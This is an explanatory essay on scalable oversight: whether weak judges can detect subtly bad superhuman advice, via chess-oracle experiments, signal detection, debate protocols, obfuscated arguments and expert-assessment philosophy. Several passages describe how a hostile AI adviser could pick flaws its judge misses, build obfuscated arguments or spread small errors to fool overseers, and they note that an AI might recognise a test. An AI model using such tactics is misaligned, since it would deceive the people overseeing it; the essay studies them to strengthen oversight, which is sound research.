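# Can weak evaluators tell subtly bad superhuman recommendations from good ones?

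## What a weak evaluator has to do, and how success is measured

People often act on advice they could not have worked out themselves, whether from doctors or, increasingly, from computer programs that outperform them at the task. People have long asked whether non-experts can tell when an expert's advice is bad. AI safety researchers face the same question in scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes as supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires.

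A club chess player is in the middle of a game when an engine, a program far stronger than any human player, suggests a rook move the player would never have considered. The player sees nothing wrong with the move and no particular merit in it, and has to decide whether to play it. If the engine works as it should, the move is probably better than anything the player would find alone, but if someone has tampered with the engine, the move may lose the game six turns later. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed setting up this situation deliberately. Their player knows the odds that the adviser is friendly or hostile but not which it is, and the odds are bad enough that always obeying the adviser would be worse than always ignoring it. They wanted to find out whether a player who judges the advice can do better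 than one who always obeys or always ignores it.

The player is a weak evaluator, meaning a person or model that judges advice it could not have produced itself. The rook move is a superhuman recommendation because it comes from a source more competent at the task than any available human judge. A subtly bad recommendation at first looks as good to the judge as sound advice does, but leads to a clearly worse result. Whether a recommendation is subtly bad depends on the judge, since a move that fools a club player might not fool a grandmaster. The definition says "at first" because if no amount of further checking could reveal a difference, the judge could only guess. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, compares the judge to a student marking the teacher's solution, and gives the example of a book summary. Anyone can reject a summary that is gibberish, but to reject a coherent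 one the judge may have to read the book.

### Three tasks that look like one

The club player has to accept or reject a single move, which requires a standard for how good a move ought to be. If two engines suggest different moves and the player must pick one, the player only needs a sense of which is better. Choosing which engine to rely on for the rest of the season may take no understanding of any move, because the player can look up which engine's advice has been winning. Huyen notes that the result of a chess game is easier to judge than the strength of one move in it.

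A judge can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had the language model GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers that had reference scores. When the model scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, it gave both the same score in about 60% of pairs and favoured the better answer 60.5% of the time, counting each tie as half right. When it saw the same two answers side by side, that figure rose to 80.6%. The model had most of the information it needed to tell the answers apart in both cases, but its separate scores were too coarse to reflect it.

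But comparison can also make a judge easier to sway. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers in which a judge model already preferred one, rewrote the other to be more assertive, wordy or flattering, and had the model judge again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the model compared the answers side by side, and in 9% when it scored them separately. Comparing answers directly seems to magnify every difference between them, including the ones that don't matter. Separate scores may be steadier partly because they are coarse, which also hurt them in Landesberg's test. A judge that gives nearly every answer the same score is hard to sway but not very useful. Both experiments used models as judges, and Tripathi and colleagues measured flips against the judge's own earlier preference rather than the truth.

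Trusting an adviser is also different from trusting its advice. Miller and colleagues imagine a game with N doors, one of which hides a prize, and an adviser who knows where it is. Following the advice improves the player's odds whenever the chance that the adviser is friendly exceeds 1/N. With ten doors and an adviser who is hostile four times in five, the player should still follow the advice, because it gives a 20% chance of winning, compared with 10% for a random pick. Conversely, an adviser with an excellent record can still be wrong about a particular recommendation.

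### Honest mistakes and chosen flaws

An honest adviser makes mistakes because of its own limits, without aiming for the judge's blind spots, but a hostile adviser chooses flaws because it expects the judge to miss them. Miller and colleagues reason that a hostile chess adviser could not suggest blatant blunders, since the player would stop listening. It would have to steer the game towards positions where a losing move looks natural until the opponent punishes it.

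The judge's task is harder when an adviser deliberately uses flaws that are hard to catch. Suppose half of honest mistakes are easy to catch and half are hard, and the judge catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. It then catches 60% of honest mistakes overall, but 30% of the flaws from an adviser that uses only hard ones. An experimenter who measured the judge on honest mistakes would overestimate its catch rate against this adviser by a factor of two.

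This can happen without anyone intending it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that training a model on human approval has the same effect: the remaining errors are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. Training on approval repeatedly filters out the flaws that reviewers catch, which removes more easy flaws than hard ones. Among 100 flaws from the example, half easy and half hard, one round of review removes 45 easy ones and 15 hard ones. This leaves 40 flaws, 35 of them hard, and a second reviewer of equal skill would catch only about 38% of the 40.

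Honest mistakes can also be hard to catch. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make errors that reviewers don't look for because no person would make them. In their example, a research program gives a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Miller and colleagues point out that a hostile adviser also faces difficulties. It must understand how people see a chessboard, and if it recommends strong moves to gain the player's trust, it may give the player a position they can win without help. Their friendly adviser has difficulty too, because the best move sometimes looks weird to a human and a hostile adviser can make any argument that a friendly one can. An evaluator who guards against deliberate flaws will therefore reject some excellent advice.

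### Counting the errors

A weak evaluator can fail by approving a bad recommendation (a false acceptance) or by rejecting a good one (a false rejection). How much each error matters depends on the base rate, which is the share of bad recommendations among all those judged.

Suppose 5 of 100 recommendations are bad. The judge catches 60% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 20% of the good ones.

| | Bad | Good | Total |
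|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 | 19 | 22 |
| Accepted | 2 | 76 | 78 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The judge flags 22 recommendations, and only 3 of them are bad, so about one flag in seven is correct. Of the 78 it accepts, 2 are bad. The review cuts the share of bad advice from 5% to about 2.6%, but it also rejects 19 good recommendations. If half of all recommendations were bad and the judge's error rates stayed the same, three in four flags would be correct.

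Whether using the judge is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad recommendation does relative to the benefit of a good one. Compared with accepting everything, using the judge avoids 3 bad recommendations but loses 19 good ones, so it is better only if one bad recommendation does more harm than about six good ones do good. Compared with ignoring the adviser, it gains 76 good recommendations but lets in 2 bad ones, so it is better unless one bad recommendation does more harm than 38 good ones do good. Below that range it is better to accept everything, and above it to ignore the adviser.

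Overall accuracy is a poor summary here. This judge is right 79% of the time, but a judge who accepted everything would be right 95% of the time and catch no bad advice. A judge's score should instead be compared with chance, the score that guessing would produce. In a choice between two answers, chance is 50%. For accepting and rejecting, there is no single chance figure, but a guesser flags good and bad advice at the same rate, so the evidence of skill is the gap between the 60% of bad advice this judge flags and the 20% of good advice it flags.

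That gap changes when the judge becomes stricter or more lenient. Signal detection theory separates a judge's sensitivity (how well the judge can tell good advice from bad) from the criterion (where the judge draws the line between them). Wichchukit and O'Mahony (2010), in *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering*, explain the measure of sensitivity, d′, as the distance between the two kinds of advice in units of the noise that blurs them. On the theory's standard assumptions, the judge in the example has a d′ of about 1.1. If the same judge rejected only 5% of good advice, the share of bad advice caught would drop to about 29%. If the judge instead had to choose between one good and one bad piece of advice, the judge would not need a criterion and would be right about 78% of the time. The same level of skill can therefore produce a score of 60%, 29% or 78%, so comparing headline figures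 from different experiments requires care.

The base rate also changes people's criterion, meaning how much evidence they need before they call a case positive. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites image-search studies in which making targets rarer raised the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%. It reports that the criterion shifts far more than sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets. Typically, half the cases in laboratory studies are positive, compared with well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. An experiment in which half the advice is bad may therefore overstate how often a judge would object in practice. But this evidence comes from pictures, not arguments, and in several of the reviewed studies the effect appeared only when observers learned after each trial whether they had been right, which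 someone judging superhuman advice may never learn.

### More than one flaw, more than one judge

Suppose a plan contains two flawed steps, either of which would ruin it, and the judge has a 60% chance of catching each, independently. To repair the plan, the judge must catch both flaws, and the chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. To reject the plan, the judge needs to catch at least one, and the chance of that is 84%. If the judge has the same blind spot for both flaws, and so catches both or neither, each chance becomes 60%.

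If one judge catches 60% of bad recommendations and wrongly rejects 20% of good ones, two independent judges who can each veto will catch 84% and wrongly reject 36%. But judges are seldom independent. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students on average missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, and taking the majority verdict of seven students made the miss rate worse. If each judge is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. The students shared a bias towards calling cells non-cancerous, and voting amplified it. They got no feedback during the main trials, so the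 bias apparently arose because the experimenters had told them how rare the cancerous cells were.

This bias can be partly corrected. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept cancerous cells at 20% of the images that needed labels but raised them to 50% of the images that came with feedback. People missed fewer cancerous cells as a result, and also missed fewer when they gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

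### Studying advice that nobody can grade

Human experts cannot grade truly superhuman advice from their own knowledge, so researchers study the same problem at lower levels of ability. They pick a judge who is weaker than the adviser, and a task for which they know the ground truth (the correct verdict) but hide it from the judge.

The best-known version is sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. Bowman and colleagues describe non-experts trying to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only grade the result at the end. In their example, people without medical training try to make a model give only sound medical advice, without consulting clinicians or medical texts.

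Their own experiment used questions with known answers instead of experts, and people working with a model did better than either the model alone or the same people unaided. Some questions came from specialist exams, and others were about a story of about 5,000 words that participants had five minutes to read, so they were limited by time rather than knowledge. On each task the researchers excluded one of the five participants from the results because that person did better alone than the model did, which left no capability gap to study in that person's case. On the exam questions, the excluded participant scored 84% unaided and the other four scored 57%.

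Bowkis and colleagues recommend two kinds of stand-in for future work: tasks that experts can check and non-experts cannot, and finished research too recent for the model to have seen its results. Tasks of the first kind can only test flaws that some human can recognise. If a method lets laypeople judge these tasks as well as experts do, that is evidence that it can close the gap between laypeople and experts, but only weak evidence about how it would handle arguments that no human can follow, which Bowkis and colleagues think future systems may produce. Failure is more informative, because a judge who misses flaws that an expert can see has no obvious reason to do better with flaws that nobody can see.

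Chess avoids part of this problem because the engine is stronger than every human and another engine can grade its moves. Miller and colleagues add a useful control by having the player commit to a move before seeing the advice, then either keep it or switch to a suggested one. This shows whether the advice changed the player's choice. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner within hours, and most decisions people want advice on have neither. A club player who wants to check a recommended rook move must also calculate some of the lines that follow it, which is much of what the engine did to find the move.

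Verification asymmetry is the degree to which checking an answer is easier than finding it, and a body of theory covers when it is large. A finished sudoku takes moments to check. But Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is about as much work as adding them, and that checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it.

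## Theory: when checking advice is easier than producing it

Someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 could try dividing by each prime number in turn, starting with 2. They would need 23 divisions to reach the answer, 83 × 97. Anyone given that answer can confirm it with one multiplication. The difference in effort grows rapidly with the size of the number, and the security of the RSA encryption system depends on it.

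Factoring and sudoku solutions are much easier to check than to produce, while a sum of long numbers takes about as much work to check as to produce. An essay full of false claims takes more work to check than to write. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that anyone can recommend a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

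How much easier a task is to check than to do depends partly on what the checker wants to know. Wei notes that engineers take years to write a website like Instagram, while a layperson can quickly see whether it works. But the same layperson can't see whether it stores passwords safely. Preparation can also make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and good tests save a programmer from reading the code. Nobody can write an answer key for superhuman advice, because that would require knowing the answer. Tests are more promising because people can often write them for programs they couldn't write themselves, though the tests cover only what their author thought of.

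Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. A checker can handle many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions, instead of only passing or failing them.

His "verifier's law" is that the better a task meets these conditions, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He wrote the conditions for training, and the fourth offers little protection against a hostile adviser, who can pick the few solutions that the check gets wrong.

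### Answers that come with a certificate

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory they require, describes the sudoku end of the scale exactly. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as the square or the cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. If the question is whether 8,051 has a factor between 2 and 90, the number 83 is a certificate. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that NP contains problems outside P, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find.

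A certificate protects the judge even from a hostile adviser. It doesn't matter who suggested 83 or why, because the judge can check by division whether it is a factor. A computer-checked mathematical proof gives the same kind of protection.

But most advice comes without a certificate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Someone who hears only the answer "Alaska" can't tell whether there is a better destination, and to show that there isn't one, the adviser would have to rule out everywhere else. Similarly, showing that a plan has no fatal flaw means ruling out every way it might fail. In chess, proving that a rook move wins means having an answer to every reply, and then to every reply after that. If the opponent has 30 possible replies each time, looking three replies ahead produces 27,000 lines of play.

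Chess has rules that define a win, but for many decisions nobody could write down a procedure for checking the advice, even with unlimited time to run it. Whether a contract is fair to both parties, for example, is partly a matter of judgement, so the question isn't in NP or any other complexity class until someone decides how to represent that judgement.

### The halting objection

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that people think of verification as easy because they think of problems in NP, which are by definition the problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops running. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" will do, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

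To prove this, suppose a checker always gave the right answer. A programmer could use it to write a contrary program, which reads the text of any program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text. If the checker's answer is yes, the contrary program runs forever, and if the answer is no, it halts. When the contrary program is given its own text, it halts exactly when the checker's answer is that it doesn't, so the checker is wrong about at least one program.

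One reply is that a judge doesn't have to rule on every program. Someone who asks for a program that halts and receives an obscure one can ask for something simpler. A judge who does this will reject more good answers. That hardly matters if plenty of good answers are also clear, but it matters a lot if the best answer is obscure, as the engine's rook move is to the club player.

Another reply is that the judge only has to check one program, while the proof concerns a single method that must work for all programs. If the program halts, running it until it stops serves as a kind of certificate, but this could take longer than the judge's lifetime.

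Technically, checking the answer to a given question is never harder than answering it, because a checker who can answer the question can ignore the certificate and start from scratch. But this doesn't help a weak evaluator, who can't answer the question.

The first two replies become much weaker when the adviser picks the flaw. Consider a program that starts with the number 1, keeps subtracting 0.1, and stops when it reaches exactly 0. It looks as if it will stop after ten steps. With the number format that most programming languages use for decimals, it runs forever, because the computer stores 0.1 only approximately and ten subtractions leave a tiny remainder instead of 0. A judge who rejects whatever is unclear would accept this program, because it looks clear. Having only one program to check also helps the judge little if a hostile adviser searched through thousands to find one that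 the judge would get wrong.

Yet once someone has pointed out this flaw, the judge can easily confirm it by running the program for eleven steps and watching the number drop below zero. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the key hypothesis behind debate in similar terms: in many fields, identifying the flaw in a wrong answer may be easier than directly verifying a right one.

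*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted New York State laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who passed the laws didn't realise how much power they were giving him. To be sure of catching those phrases, they would have needed expert lawyers to check every line, but an opponent who knew the law as well as Moses did could have told them which lines to read.

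### Questioning a single adviser

A weak judge can sometimes check a stronger advisor's claim by asking questions. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) describe an interactive proof as an exchange in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. An honest prover should be able to convince the verifier of a true statement, and the verifier should reject a false one with high probability, whatever the prover does.

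A colour-blind judge can check an adviser's claim that two balls, which look identical to the judge, have different colours. The judge holds the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. The adviser can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but has to guess if the balls are identical, so they will be right only half the time. Over 20 rounds, a lying adviser has less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly every time.

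The same approach can verify enormous calculations. Suppose a rule gives each pair of numbers x and y the value 2x + y + 3xy, and the adviser claims that the values for the four pairs made of 0s and 1s add up to 9. A judge who doesn't want to add them up can proceed as follows:

1. The judge asks for the total over y = 0 and y = 1 as a formula in x. The honest answer is 7x + 1. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 1 and 8, which add up to 9 as claimed.
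2. The judge picks a random x, say 10. The formula gives 71, so the adviser is now committed to a total of 71 for x = 10.
3. The judge asks for the rule at x = 10 as a formula in y. The honest answer is 20 + 31y, whose values at 0 and 1 are 20 and 51, which add up to 71.
4. The judge picks a random y, say 4. The formula gives 144, and the original rule also gives 144 at x = 10 and y = 4, so the judge accepts.

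An adviser who claimed a total of 10 would have to give a false formula in the first step, because the true one adds up to 9. The graphs of the two formulas are straight lines, so they cross at most once. If the judge picks x at random from 0 to 100, there is about a 99% chance that the false formula gives a wrong total for that x, which the adviser must then defend. With 30 variables instead of two, the judge would need only 30 rounds of questions to check a sum of over a billion values.

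Extending this method led to a well-known theorem in complexity theory that a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

But the method depends on having a formula. In the last step, the judge looked up the rule's value at x = 10 and y = 4, although the original claim was only about 0s and 1s. Human judgement has no values for numbers other than 0 and 1. If 0 means leaving a clause out of a contract and 1 means putting it in, no lawyer can assess the contract that contains the clause ten times. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the theorem is false for calculations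 that consult a black box, which one can ask questions but can't look inside. Theorists represent human judgement as a black box of this kind.

### Adding an opponent

Debate doesn't require seeing inside the AI systems. In the version that Irving and colleagues proposed, two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, but the debaters may give the same answer, so the rules don't force either to lie.

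In the holiday example, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. It leaves out other considerations, such as the beaches in Bali or the summer weather in Alaska. If both sides always choose their best argument, the single line of argument they follow is evidence about all the lines they left out. Similarly, a novice can judge a game of Go between two masters by the final score.

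Irving and colleagues show that, in theory, a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE if two debaters play optimally. Without debaters, the judge can decide problems in P. If one adviser, Alice, can show the judge a certificate, the judge can decide problems in NP. If a second adviser, Bob, can reply, the judge is evaluating a claim of the form "there is a statement by Alice such that, for every reply by Bob, Alice's side holds up". Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". By a standard result, any PSPACE problem can be written as a chain of this kind, with a polynomial number of links and a polynomial-time check at the end.

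One of their examples is counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims that there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are actually 18. She must split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob then picks the half in which she is lying. They repeat this with the chosen half until one number is left, which reduces the dispute to whether that number is prime.

| Range in dispute | True number of primes | Alice's claim |
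|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 18 | 19 |
| 33–64 | 7 | 8 |
| 49–64 | 3 | 4 |
| 49–56 | 1 | 2 |
| 49–52 | 0 | 1 |
| 51–52 | 0 | 1 |
| 51 | 0 | 1 |

Alice has to include the extra prime somewhere in her counts, and she ends up claiming that 51 is prime. The judge sees that 51 is 3 × 17 and decides for Bob. The judge checked six additions and one number instead of 64 numbers. A range of a billion numbers would take only about 30 rounds.

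In another format, cross-examination, Alice writes out her whole calculation and Bob points to one step that is wrong. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show that if the calculation is a circuit of a million elementary operations, the judge has to read only about 20 bits (yes-or-no digits) to find Bob's step and three more to check whether Alice got it right. They also prove that for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

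These proofs assume a judge who never makes a mistake about the final step, and debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call it an empirical question whether people are good enough judges. A debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long might end in a dispute over one inference on page 1,729, full of words the judge has never seen. The judge might also hold a false belief that neither debater thinks to challenge. Debaters may also be unable to put some of their knowledge into arguments. Recchia and colleagues imagine a debater who has to predict the next word of a document. The debater may have a good sense of which word is most likely without being able to explain why, and training it to win debates might teach it to choose a word that is easier to defend.

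### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob won the argument about primes because he knew which half of the range contained the lie. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that when people held debates of this kind about physics problems, dishonest debaters could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where the error was. This is called the obfuscated-arguments problem.

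Suppose, for example, that a number is the product of two huge primes, but Alice claims it is prime. She divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can quickly test that the number isn't prime, so he knows at least one of the thousand claims is false. But to say which one, he would have to know roughly where a factor lies, and narrowing that down round after round would mean factoring the number. Alice can make her argument without knowing where the factors are either.

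If one of the thousand claims is false and the judge can somehow check 20 picked at random, the judge has a 2% chance of finding the false one. Otherwise the judge sees 20 true claims, just as in an honest argument. Bob insists there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest Bob would say the same about a sound argument.

Barnes and Christiano don't think factoring would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that finding factors is hard. They were more worried by the physics arguments, which had no such feature to distinguish them from honest ones. The dishonest debater supports the wrong answer with a related claim that an honest debater might also make, and that is about as likely to be true as false if the answer is wrong. The debater then supports that claim with others of the same kind. The resulting argument is long and depends on many steps, but this was also true of the honest arguments.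 To side correctly with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about individual steps.

They concluded that debate can be trusted only with arguments that are short enough to search for a mistake, or robust enough to be wrong only if they contain many mistakes. This excludes a lot of what experts know. Long experience with similar cases may give an expert good reason to be 90% confident in an answer, even if the expert can't write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

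### Ways around the problem

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoid obfuscation in doubly-efficient debate by making Alice write out her full reasoning in steps that a person could judge. Bob can go through the steps himself, so he can always find a wrong one if there is one, and the judge checks the step he points to. The honest side needs only a little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is.

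This requires that the full reasoning exists in a form people could check, and that it is short enough for the AI system to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why these requirements might not be met. An AI system may have learned shortcuts from its training data that no person could follow. If it solves a problem in a million steps, and the version people could check takes the square of that, the debate would need a trillion steps. Alice could instead state her shortcuts as claims and expand only the ones Bob challenges, but then she can again make a thousand claims of which one is false, and Bob may not know which to challenge.

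*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question she relies on. In the factoring case, Bob could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice where the factors lie. He knows the answer, so he can catch her if she claims there are none. But for some kinds of problem, making up a question with a known answer is as hard as solving one, and Alice might also notice that the question is a test.

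*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes debate so that Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she picked, and a human judges the last claim. When Alice correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error, she earns points in proportion to its size.

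Suppose Alice makes 100 claims, and she and Bob both know that one is false but not which one. Bob gives each claim a 99% chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is almost certainly true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point and she earns almost nothing. To do better, she would have to know which claim is false.

But an honest Alice can also lose if Bob is allowed to doubt everything slightly. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, in which small doubts about the steps don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each of the smaller claims has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. If an argument has 100 steps and all of them must hold, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step could add up to a 100% chance that the conclusion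 is wrong. The protocol rejects correct arguments if their ρ is too large, so it accepts more false rejections to avoid false acceptances. Mathematical proofs usually depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those parts of an argument to a computer proof checker.

The guarantee also requires that Alice can answer all the smaller claims correctly when she is honest. Bob needs more computation than Alice, and the gap grows exponentially with the number of claims per round, so each round can contain only a few. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. According to the paper's July 2026 version, the main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the last three of the six authors found and fixed the error.

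*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these limits. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it, and Alice asserts that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is lying about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of those 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of exposing her, without knowing anything about the papers. If she asserts that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single lie is enough to change the result, and Bob's chance falls to one in 50. In their protocol, Bob checks how sensitive Alice's argument is to such errors, and she loses at once if it is too sensitive.

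If each claim rests on 99 others and the debate goes three levels deep, there are about 970,000 claims at the bottom. If Bob has a one in four chance of picking a false claim at each level, he has a one in 64 chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom, and about 190 repetitions give him a 95% chance of reaching at least one. This holds for every individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better on this kind of argument.

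Robust arguments can make the second adviser unnecessary. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. They show that a judge can question a single adviser if a small share of wrong answers would not change the conclusion. Suppose it takes errors in more than 10% of the answers to change it. Then a judge who checks 30 answers at random has about a 96% chance of finding an error if the conclusion is false. Chen and colleagues suggest making arguments more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This would remove random mistakes but not a bias that the people share, like that of the students who missed cancerous cells.

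### What makes a flaw hard to see

A judge can easily miss a rare flaw that the conclusion depends on. If one clause of a 1,000-clause law is flawed, a judge who checks 20 clauses has a 2% chance of reading it. An opponent who knows where the flaw is solves this problem completely by pointing it out. The problem also goes away if the argument is robust, meaning that no single flaw can overturn its conclusion.

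Errors can also be spread over many steps, so that no step looks wrong. Suppose a cost estimate is the product of 40 factors, and the adviser makes each one 2% too low. Each factor is within the usual margin of error, but the true cost is about 2.2 times the estimate. An opponent who may attack only one factor can show only a 2% error. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that the opponent can attack overconfidence. But some ways of scoring confidence reward overconfidence. In an example from Barnes and Christiano, an honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance of being true and a dishonest one gives it 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore use a scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes heavily enough that honest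 debaters score better on average.

Bad advice can look good until its effects appear. The bison and broccoli diet may seem to work for months, and a bad chess move may not lose the game until six turns later. Debaters can describe these effects before they happen, but only as far ahead as the length of the debate allows. Irving and colleagues consider a game that the judge can follow for 100 moves. If the losing side can delay its defeat until move 101, the judge never sees it. They suggest rewarding a debater who successfully argues that the question can't be settled in the time available, which would replace a wrong answer with an admission of ignorance.

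The judge may also lack a fact that would reveal the flaw. The traveller thought Bali was a good choice until Alice mentioned the passport, and the program that subtracts 0.1 looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how computers store decimals. An opponent can supply such facts, but they help only if the judge can confirm them, by looking up passport waiting times or running the program. Otherwise the judge just has two assertions to choose between. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if the judge never sees the coin.

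## Studies of laypeople choosing between experts

A judge who can't check two experts' claims can still ask which expert is more likely to be right. In the philosophical paper *Experts*, Goldman (2001) compares a novice in this position to a juror hearing two eyewitnesses who contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman asks whether a novice can assess experts in a similar way. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates had already wondered whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

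Goldman calls a claim esoteric if the novice can't tell whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can. Much of what experts say in support of their conclusions is esoteric, but an esoteric claim can become exoteric. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, because predicting one takes astronomy. On the day itself, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check the prediction by looking up, without knowing any astronomy.

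Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

1. The arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's.
2. How many other experts agree with each of them.
3. What other experts think of their competence, including degrees and licences.
4. Their interests and biases.
5. Their track records.

### Clues that an adviser can supply

If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman thinks a novice who can't follow the arguments may still take this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, of who knows more. He puts less trust in quick, smooth answers, because coaching can produce them. But a novice may also mistake a sentence that sounds like a rebuttal for a real one, and an adviser who wants the novice's trust can supply many such sentences. Even a perfect reading of the dispute would only reveal who knows more. The judge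 of a superhuman adviser already knows that the adviser knows more, and needs to find out whether it is using that knowledge to help.

Counting how many experts agree helps a novice only if the experts reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose an expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A novice who starts at even odds should be 80% confident after this expert endorses a claim, and 94% confident after a second, independent expert of the same quality agrees. If the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, the novice should stay at 80%, no matter how many others do the same. Goldman shows that this holds even for followers who repeat the expert only some of the time, provided they are as likely to do so when the claim is false as when it is true. Similarly, a club player who asks ten copies of the same chess engine about a rook move gets no more evidence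 than from asking one.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that this principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Followers certainly provide some evidence about an expert in some cases, such as when they compared several experts before choosing that one. But an adviser that wants many followers has no reason to recruit such careful ones.

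Other experts award degrees and licences, so Goldman treats these credentials as another form of agreement among experts. They show how someone performed in an examination, which a dishonest expert can pass as easily as an honest one.

A novice can learn more about an expert's honesty from the expert's interests. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Knowing who paid for a study helps even a reader who understands no pharmacology. But an adviser can hide its interests, and Goldman warns that outsiders struggle to spot a bias that a whole field shares, because the other experts they might ask share it too.

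### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Someone who knows no astronomy can see that an astronomer's predicted eclipses happen on time and conclude that the astronomer knows something. Luck is an unlikely explanation for success when there were countless possible answers, as when engineers had to find a series of steps that would land a spacecraft on the moon. Once novices have verified a few experts, they can ask those experts about others. But some novices, such as jurors hearing expert witnesses, have no opportunity to look up track records.

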